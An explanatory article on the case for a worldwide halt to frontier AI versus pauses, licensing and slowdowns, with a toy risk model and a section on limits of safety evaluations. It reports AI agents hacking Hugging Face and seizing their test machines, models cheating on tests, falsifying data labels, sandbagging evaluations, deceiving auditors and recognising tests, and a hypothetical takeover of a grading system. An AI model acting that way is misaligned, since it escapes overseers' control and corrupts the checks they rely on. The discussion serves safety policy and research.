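# Why alignment pessimists call for a full halt to AI development rather than conditional pauses or slowdowns

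## What a halt, a threshold pause, a licence and a slowdown each do

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations it never encountered in training. Alignment pessimists think that, at the current pace of development, nobody will learn how to do this for a superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive work, before one is built. The best known of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads. They ask governments for a halt, meaning a worldwide stop to the advance of general AI capability, starting now and with no end date.

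Many people who share some of the pessimists' fear want less than a full halt. Some would have developers stop only when a model becomes dangerous, some want an authority to license each powerful model, and some want the whole industry to go more slowly. The pessimists find all these measures insufficient, for reasons that depend on how developers make AI systems.

### Training, opacity and alignment

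Every leading AI system is built with deep learning. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The parameters start out close to random. Engineers feed the network an example, score how far its output is from the desired one, and use an algorithm to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. After enough repetitions on enough text, the network predicts text well. Developers then train it further, rewarding it for giving answers that human raters prefer and for completing tasks, until it works as an assistant or as an agent that operates a computer on its own.

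Nobody writes down how the system should reason. *The Problem*, MIRI's long statement of its position from December 2024, describes such systems as "grown". It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution; the designers understand the principle but not the creatures. Anyone with access can print out the parameters, but nobody can reliably read from them what the system aims at or why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by tracing which parts of a network do what. MIRI cites two of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who both warned in June 2024, more than two years ago, against thinking that the field had the problem under control.

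Opacity would matter less if training reliably gave a system the aim its developers intended. Getting training to do this is the problem of inner alignment, while outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right aim. Suppose developers reward a coding system whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. The system might end up aiming to write correct software, or it might aim to make the tests pass by any means, including tampering with them. Unless someone catches the tampering, both kinds of system earn the same score, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. MIRI's staff regard inner alignment as the more basic difficulty, and their favourite comparison is with human appetite. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well, but people inherited a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served that purpose only until junk food became available.

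### The letter of March 2023 and Yudkowsky's answer

The present dispute took shape in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risk, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols, while other AI work continued.

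More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and the count later passed 30,000. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that compute, the amount of computation used in training, could serve as a proxy for a model's power, so a pause might cover every training run above some threshold. It also conceded that its listed governance reforms would take longer than six months. No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) half a year later that he had not expected the companies to stop, and he blamed a "race to the bottom".

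Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium. Writing in TIME on 29 March 2023, he called the moratorium "better than no moratorium" but far too little. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could take at least half as long. He also argued that researchers could not learn from a failure, as they normally do in other fields, because nobody would survive it.

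He asked instead for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have liked to exempt systems that work only on biology and never learn to talk or plan, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as training methods become more efficient. They should also be willing, he wrote, to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he clarified two days later that he meant conventional strikes, which an alliance should carry out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the programme.

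When people report that Yudkowsky "rejects" limited pauses, they usually mean that he considers them insufficient. His tone has since hardened. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that when his book with Soares came out in 2025, he told the New York Times he would call it a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. Any other result, he said, would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". By that description, a lesser measure is still better than nothing, but barely.

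The fixed six-month pause quickly lost its supporters. Nobody argued for it when the Centre for Effective Altruism held an online debate about pausing later in 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would not have delayed them. Some also feared that chips would keep improving during the pause, making capability jump when it ended. Alexander sorted the positions that did have supporters, and three of the four policies below come from them.

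### Four policies

Under a halt, nobody anywhere may push general AI capability further until an agreed exit condition is met. Existing systems can stay in use. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that by an "off switch" he meant the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop the frontier from advancing, not shutting down all AI (testimony on openparliament.ca). MIRI's draft treaty would allow narrow work such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

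Under a threshold pause, also called a conditional pause, development continues unless a model reaches a stated capability before stated safeguards exist. A company can promise to stop at that point, or a law can require it. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so a pause should do the most good just before dangerous systems arrive. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that a country two years ahead of its rival can pause for just under two years and still be in front. The leading laboratory could even do this alone. The weakness, he adds, is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead really is.

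Under a licensing regime, nobody may train or deploy a covered model until an authority accepts evidence that it is safe. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small models and trivial reuse with little review. It would examine new frontier models closely, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves.

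A slowdown lets development continue at a limited pace and doesn't depend on findings about any model. For example, lawmakers might cap training compute and raise the cap on a schedule, or each new generation of models might have to wait some months after the last. In the 2026 debate, this is usually called "pacing".

| Policy | Trigger | Scope | Burden of proof | Default when evidence is missing | Exit condition |
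|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | None: it starts now | All developers worldwide; general capability, with narrow uses exempt | On those who want to resume | The stop continues | Good grounds for thinking that superhuman systems can be safe; some versions add public consent |
| Threshold pause | A model reaches a stated capability before the safeguards exist | The developer, or the models, that crossed the line | On evaluators to show that the model crossed it; afterwards on the developer | Development continues | The stated safeguards are in place |
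| Licensing regime | A developer wants to train or deploy a covered model | One model at a time, within the authority's jurisdiction | On the developer | That model waits | The authority accepts the evidence for that model |
| Slowed scaling | A date or a compute limit that lawmakers or companies set in advance | Every developer at the frontier that the rule covers | On nobody | Development continues at the limited pace | The schedule ends, or someone raises the cap |

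The policies differ most in how they treat missing evidence. If a developer's tests on a new model are inconclusive, a threshold pause lets work continue, because nobody has shown that the model crossed the threshold. Slowed scaling also lets work continue, with the next model due a little later. A licensing authority that followed its own rule would refuse to license the model. Under a halt, the developer could not have trained it. Pessimists expect tests of opaque systems to be inconclusive most of the time, which is a large part of why they see no protection in a policy that lets development continue by default.

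Actual rules can fall between these types. A company could decide that failing to rule out a dangerous capability counts as reaching it, which would make its threshold pause more like a licence. A licensing authority that set a standard no developer could meet would impose something like a halt within its own borders. But it could not bind developers elsewhere, and people who think that one superintelligence anywhere is fatal consider that gap decisive.

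### Indefinite and permanent

A halt is conditional too, since development can restart once somebody shows that it is safe, whereas a threshold pause lets development continue until somebody shows danger. The main proposals are for an indefinite halt, which has no end date but can be lifted, rather than a permanent one. MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would hold back superintelligence until development can proceed without the catastrophic risks the paper describes. A statement that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

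In practice, people living under a halt may find it hard to distinguish from a permanent ban. If Yudkowsky is right that safety could take thirty years or more, the halt would last a generation. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that temporary moratoria tend to become permanent, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, doubted that a total stop could last more than a few decades, because better chips and training methods would let people build powerful systems on ever smaller machines. Becoming permanent or collapsing too early would defeat the purpose of a halt, so it has to be designed to prevent both.

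### Who asks for a halt now

In September 2026 Soares restated in the news outlet Zeteo that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He wrote that a weaker claim, that rushing to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, had become a mainstream view among AI researchers. A month later he put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50% (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term, but gives no date. Soares does not regard extinction as inevitable. He wants states to treat rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and said that with an unlimited budget he would buy up the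 chip supply chain.

Others have joined the demand. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The campaigners are not united, however. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, told Shapira that Yudkowsky's public behaviour damages the cause.

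Someone can be very alarmed about AI without supporting a halt. Paul Christiano, who co-invented training models on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. Yet Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the security and risk management to brake hard later. He also explains why shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

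After the 2023 debate, Manheim was convinced that the disagreement was mostly about predictions rather than values. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, took companies' success in making chatbots behave as a sign that alignment was going well. Her critics replied that a system with quite different aims would behave just as nicely while humans still had power over it.

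## The argument from unsolved alignment to a halt

Most of the predictions that divide supporters and opponents of a halt belong to a single argument. Yudkowsky and Soares made it at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI makes it more briefly in its other publications. It has five premises:

1. Training gives an AI system aims that nobody chose and nobody can read.
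2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
3. Success in controlling weaker systems does not carry over to the first system able to overpower humanity.
4. Nobody can say in advance which system that will be.
5. A few more months or years of research on the same kind of AI will not fix this.

If all five premises are true, governments should halt the advance of general AI now and lift the halt only when someone knows how to build a superintelligence safely. The first four premises are reasons not to build one today. The fifth is MIRI's reason for thinking a short delay would not help, and many people who are almost as worried as MIRI reject this premise.

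### Premise 1: nobody chooses or can read a system's aims

Rob Bensinger, who manages research communications at MIRI, stated this premise in the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). He said companies know what data they put into their systems but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". Developers score only a system's outputs, so they cannot choose the aim behind those outputs.

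Christiano sees the same problem but does not share all of MIRI's conclusions. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

A large example came in the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of the computers running their own test. Christiano thinks this followed almost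 the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

Critics doubt that the evidence supports so large a conclusion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) question the evidence in the book, which they regard as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. AI assistants mostly do roughly what their users ask, and a slightly wrong aim may do little harm. Pessimists answer, as Belrose's critics did in 2023, that good behaviour proves little while humans still hold power. The incidents of 2026 show that training can produce aims nobody intended. They don't show how far a much stronger system's aims would differ from human interests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a fairly small aim.

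### Premise 2: the catastrophe would be irreversible

An AI system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, describes how this could start with an ordinary test. If the task is hard enough, the system's best option may be to take over the grading. If that would provoke its developers, it may do better to secretly compromise the whole company, and then it needs more power to protect what it has taken. Mowshowitz also says the process could stop early, for example if the system collects its reward and loses interest, or if people notice while they can still undo the damage.

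Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth. A person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. The definition does not require that anyone dies, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would. In September 2026 he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*.

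Some critics, including the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh, accept that a superintelligence could have the wrong aims but still reject this premise. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) says that people who predict extinction treat the physical world like a chessboard, where you can be sure the better player will win without knowing the moves. He argues that in the real world, it takes a long time to haul enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation, and nobody could prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed.

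Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, makes a different objection. He expects many smaller failures first, and thinks people would learn from them and stop dangerous development if they had to. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the host replied that he sees nobody who could stop all the AI companies. Korman answered that another company might raise the alarm and the US president could then order a drone strike.

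Kaveh's point about logistics is a good reason to doubt that everyone would be dead by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, since a system might gain power over governments through hacking and persuasion long before it had built any factories. Korman's objection is more fundamental, because if people could always recover from the first disasters, they could learn by trial and error even with alignment unsolved. Mowshowitz thinks many people reject Christiano's warnings because they do not believe that an incident like the Hugging Face attack, with a far more capable model, could escalate until nobody could reverse it.

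### Premise 3: success on weaker systems does not carry over

Developers can correct a mistake in an AI system's aims only until the system can overpower them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the periods on either side of that point "before" and "after". Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it is in flight.

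The difference between "before" and "after" does not by itself show that the methods would fail. In the LessWrong discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant agreed that the two periods differ but argued that they may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The participant wrote that we cannot tell from such an abstract argument whether the risk of failure is high or low.

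The pessimists' answer depends on premise 1. Unlike a machine shipped to Australia, an AI system might change its behaviour because it has new options. While it is too weak to win, it gains by behaving well, whatever its aims are. Once it is strong enough, it still has a reason to cooperate only if it has the intended aims. Tests cannot simply recreate that moment in advance, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so around half the time. So the change from "before" to "after" does matter, but mainly for systems that already have the wrong aims. Someone who thinks training usually produces good aims can still expect success to carry over.

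### Premise 4: nobody can say which system will be the first

Developers could stop just before the first model able to win if they knew which one it would be, but Christiano doubts that they would know. In his November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz summarises, he said that current risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

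Forecasts also change quickly. In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive in about 2030. Mowshowitz writes that Lifland moved his median estimate to 2027 after METR's report. Christiano says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

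Developers may not need to know exactly which model is dangerous, though. They could leave a margin by stopping at a capability that is clearly too weak for a takeover. This is the best reply to premise 4, but it works only if progress is steady enough for the margin to last. Christiano fears that it won't be. He argues that once AI systems automate AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the whole period since the Transformer, the nearly decade-old network design that today's language models use. He cautions that the evidence is still uncertain (Raj 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). If he is right, a margin that looked comfortable could disappear within six months, and pessimists think the only reliable margin is to stop now.

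### Premise 5: a little more time will not help

Yudkowsky was pessimistic about solving alignment before the book was published. On 1 April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

MIRI objects to more than the haste of AI development. In a September 2025 blog post, it considers a scenario in which a single project does all frontier development under tight international controls, with everything else banned. The researchers would not be racing anyone and could take their time, but MIRI still thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

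Other pessimists have given several reasons, and delay would address some of them. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture debated alignment with Christiano in December 2022. According to their summary, Alfour was pessimistic because companies were racing to the bottom, alignment is hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with, and there was little time. A worldwide slowdown would ease the race and provide time, but it would not make people better at dealing with the kind of difficulty Alfour had in mind, which is the subject of premise 5.

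Premise 5 draws on the earlier premises. If nobody can read a system's aims, and good behaviour in weaker systems does not carry over to stronger ones, then another two years of the same research will mostly produce better-behaved weak systems, and evidence about those systems will not show whether stronger ones are safe. For this reason MIRI wants a treaty that gives researchers time to work out how to design superhuman minds safely, rather than a little more time to continue with present methods.

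Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes almost the opposite. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down could add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and that using that time for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In a second essay he argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz adds that only this belief could justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to build advanced AI while trying to set a good example. He concedes that for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice.

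Neither side has strong evidence about how quickly alignment research reduces the danger from a superintelligence, because nobody has one to study. Amodei relies on his judgement of current research, and Yudkowsky bases his guess of thirty years or more on how long AI research has taken so far. Christiano, whose view is somewhere between theirs, calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and does not think anyone can count on them yet.

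### What a delay buys

A simple model makes it easier to see what premise 5 adds. The model is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe, if someone builds a superintelligence after t more years of alignment research, is

R(t) = p · exp(−t/τ)

Here p is the risk if someone builds it today, and τ is the number of years research takes to cut that risk to about 37% of its starting value. A small τ means research is making good progress, and a very large τ means premise 5 is true. The table starts from p = 0.9, close to the view of MIRI's leadership.

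| Delay before someone builds it | Risk if τ = 5 years | Risk if τ = 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Six months | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Two years | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Ten years | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Thirty years | Less than 0.01 | 0.77 |

Both columns start with the same very high risk. A two-year delay removes a third of it in one column and about one per cent in the other. These proportions stay the same if the starting risk, p, is much lower. With p = 0.1, two years bring the risk down to 0.067 if τ is 5, and to 0.099 if τ is 200. The starting risk measures how much is at stake, but the share of it that a delay removes depends on τ. Someone can therefore think AI is extremely dangerous and still have good reasons to support a slowdown.

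A high starting risk calls for a long delay. With τ = 5, a two-year delay still leaves a 60% chance of catastrophe, and bringing the risk below 5% would take more than fourteen years. Lawmakers could impose a delay of that length with a fixed schedule or a very strict cap on the pace of development. With τ = 200, reaching the same level would take almost 580 years, and no government would agree to wait that long. With τ = 30, which is closer to Yudkowsky's guess about how long safety might take, a two-year delay leaves the risk at 84%.

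Pessimists hope for a discovery, some new way of building or understanding AI that removes the danger, rather than expecting alignment research to improve a little every year for centuries. The formula also covers this case if researchers have a small, constant chance of making the discovery each year and need τ years on average. Then exp(−t/τ) is the chance that nobody has made it after t years. If τ is 200, a two-year stop will end without the discovery in 99 cases out of 100, and development will resume with the risk still at 0.9. A stop that lasts until someone makes the discovery avoids this failure, provided that governments can recognise the discovery and keep the stop in place until then. This is why MIRI wants the halt to end when a condition is met rather than on a set date.

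### Wanting a pause without premise 5

Christiano has long been more optimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky, but he also wants a pause. In 2023 he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and put the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at up to about 50%, as Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) reports. His timelines were fairly long, however. The show notes for Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* give his chance of extremely powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He was then leading the push for companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, a form of threshold pause, and his organisation was working with the big laboratories to identify when models would be too unsafe to keep scaling, according to Patel's introduction.

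By November 2026 Christiano thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He put the risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them. He had changed his mind about speed because of METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic and an October surge of mathematical results from AI systems that he thought surpassed the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asks what would happen if a similar surge occurred in machine learning. Mowshowitz summarises his advice as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready.

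His estimate of the danger on the fastest path seems to have changed much less than his timelines. He gave roughly even odds in 2023 and still does, although the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. In September 2026 he also blamed the "continued difficulty of alignment", so slow research is part of his concern, but he does not say that more time would be useless. In the model, the situation could be dire even if τ were quite small, because an automated research boom might leave only a few months for t. With p = 0.5 and τ = 5, six months of research leave the risk at 0.45, while two years bring it down to 0.34, so on these numbers a pause is well worth having.

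He has another reason that does not depend on premise 5. A company might build a dangerous model, see the danger and delay its release, only for someone to steal the model or the techniques behind it. According to Mowshowitz, the company would then be in a close race with a rival even less able to proceed safely, and it could no longer risk stopping. Good security therefore has to come first.

Others have reached similar views because they think little time is left. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it is urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is working on how to solve alignment in time. He expects full superintelligence in two to three years and thinks governments should slow the race now,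 according to the forum post *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The case for a pause that starts now and ends on a condition does not need premise 5. Christiano's pause has both features, but it covers algorithmic progress at the frontier, which is less than MIRI wants to stop. Premise 5 matters more for how long a stop would have to last and whether a slowdown would be an acceptable substitute.

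### Giving premise 5 a 30% chance

Few people are certain about premise 5 either way. Someone might accept a starting risk of 0.9 but give premise 5 only a 30% chance, which in the model means putting 30% on τ = 200 and 70% on τ = 5. A two-year delay would then cut their expected risk from 0.90 to about 0.69. That is about 70% of the reduction they would expect if they were sure that time helps, so they should not dismiss a slowdown as useless.

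But they should be wary of a fixed end date. A ten-year delay would bring the expected risk down to about 0.34, and three-quarters of what remains would come from the 30% chance that premise 5 is true. A restriction that ends on a condition will lift within years if alignment turns out to be tractable and stay in place if it does not. Even a fairly sceptical person can therefore prefer a condition to a date, as long as they trust someone to judge when researchers have met it and can accept a longer wait for the possible benefits of advanced AI.

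Whether this person should campaign for a halt or a slowdown also depends on which one governments are likely to adopt. Suppose, generously, that a halt would remove the entire 0.9 risk, while a two-year slowdown would remove 0.21. If we ignore the cost of waiting, the halt is the better choice only if its chance of adoption is more than about a quarter of the slowdown's. For someone who rejects premise 5 completely, the threshold is about a third, so a 30% belief in premise 5 hardly changes the decision. With a 90% belief, the halt is still the better choice when its adoption is more than twenty times less likely than the slowdown's, and for someone who is certain of premise 5, when it is a hundred times less likely.

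These ratios don't depend on the starting risk, because each policy removes the same share of it whether one starts from 90% or from the 10% that Soares calls mainstream. A lower starting risk matters only when the calculation includes what is lost by waiting.

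## Whether any test could show that an opaque system is safe

A conditional restriction works only if someone can judge when researchers have met the condition. The obvious way to judge is to test the system, and developers call these tests evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer, and propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has the chance. AI companies already use both when deciding whether to release a model.

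Pessimists think that no current evaluation could certify a powerful, opaque system as safe. They have several reasons, which people often conflate. A test can reveal a danger, but a clean result does not rule one out. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and test conditions differ from the conditions that matter. A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Nobody can yet determine a system's aims from its parameters. The evidence is much stronger for some of these points than for others.

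### Finding an ability and ruling one out

MIRI's case on this subject comes mainly from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Peter Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model breaks into a test computer, it can do at least that much. But a failed attempt doesn't set an upper bound, because the same model might succeed with better instructions, better tools or a little more training, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all it can do.

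Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, the model exploited only 5% of the flaws. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A regulator who saw only the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless in this respect.

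A model's refusals can also hide its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's flagship model in September, includes 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The usual expert answers score 80%. Astra declined to answer many questions and scored 63%, but its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI took the cautious reading and kept its safeguards for high-risk biology in place. It describes all its capability results as lower bounds.

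If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, testers can miss some of its abilities as long as they are better than the criminals at getting dangerous work out of it. Testers have some advantages, since they can use versions without safety training and train a model specifically for dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this approach could work in principle, given enough effort and good enough security to stop attackers from stealing the model, but they think current evaluations fall well short.

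If the worry is that a system will act on its own, testers have to know what it could do, and a system more skilled than they are may do things they never thought of. Some researchers propose training a model until it shows its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people can supply examples of success, which they can't do for an attack nobody has invented.

Pessimists are equally doubtful about forecasts. Developers look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear some time before the dangerous ones. Precursors give a warning only if abilities arrive in the expected order and far enough apart, and a single improvement in training might produce both kinds at once. For misaligned systems, even a test done promptly may come too late, because a powerful model could do harm during training or while only its developer is using it.

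*Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify every assumption their evaluations rest on. If developers could not do so, development would halt. Missing evidence would then count against continuing, as it does under a full halt.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Even if testers could draw out everything a model can do, they could run only a limited number of tests. Suppose they run n independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean run does not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

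(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. Companies run popular models at enormous scale, and at that rate a billion actions would include 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion actions, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure. Few people would care much about 300,000 badly formatted spreadsheets, but even one attempt to take over the company's computers may be too many.

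The bound also holds only for conditions like the tested ones. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The formula puts the upper bound for those runs at 0.015%, but the rate in the runs without the explanation was more than ten times higher.

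Results for the same model can differ even more when different organisations design the tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model given a very hard or impossible hacking exercise will attack something outside its assignment. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and Astra 0%. In the system card, OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

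The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested much the same thing by simulating hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions left open whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the 12% result.

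The arithmetic also assumes that failures are random. Suppose instead that a system fails only in one situation, where it always fails, and that this situation comes up once in a million actions. Ten thousand randomly chosen tests have about a 1% chance of including it, but a billion actions would include it about a thousand times. A system waiting for a real chance to overpower its developers would be an even worse case, because testers can never give it one.

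### When a model recognises the test

They could simulate such a chance, but a model might recognize that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this. It collected 746 records of AI systems, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to say which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the newest model scored highest.

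The researchers asked each model directly, so the scores measure whether models can recognise a test when prompted, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. The records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's traffic. Models were also more likely to classify a conversation as real use if a Claude model had written the AI's side, and Li and colleagues warn that biases like this can be larger than the differences between models. Still, these limits probably don't fully account for scores so far above chance.

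Models may also recognise a test without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the internal signals of six models. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. They put leading models into unusual situations designed to elicit scheming, and tried a training method meant to reduce it. According to Apollo's summary page, *Scheming research*, the method reduced scheming significantly but did not eliminate it, and the models' growing ability to recognise the test environments complicates the results. The training may have given the models better aims, or the models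 may have behaved better because they noticed the test.

A month earlier, Apollo had tested GPT-5 and found that it sometimes deceived, though less often than the older model o3. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 gave auditors falsified measurements in some scenarios and deliberately did badly on an evaluation in others to keep its abilities. Apollo had given the model goals in these scenarios, and the strength of their wording changed the results considerably. The results show what a model can do when it has a reason to deceive, not how often ordinary users encounter deception.

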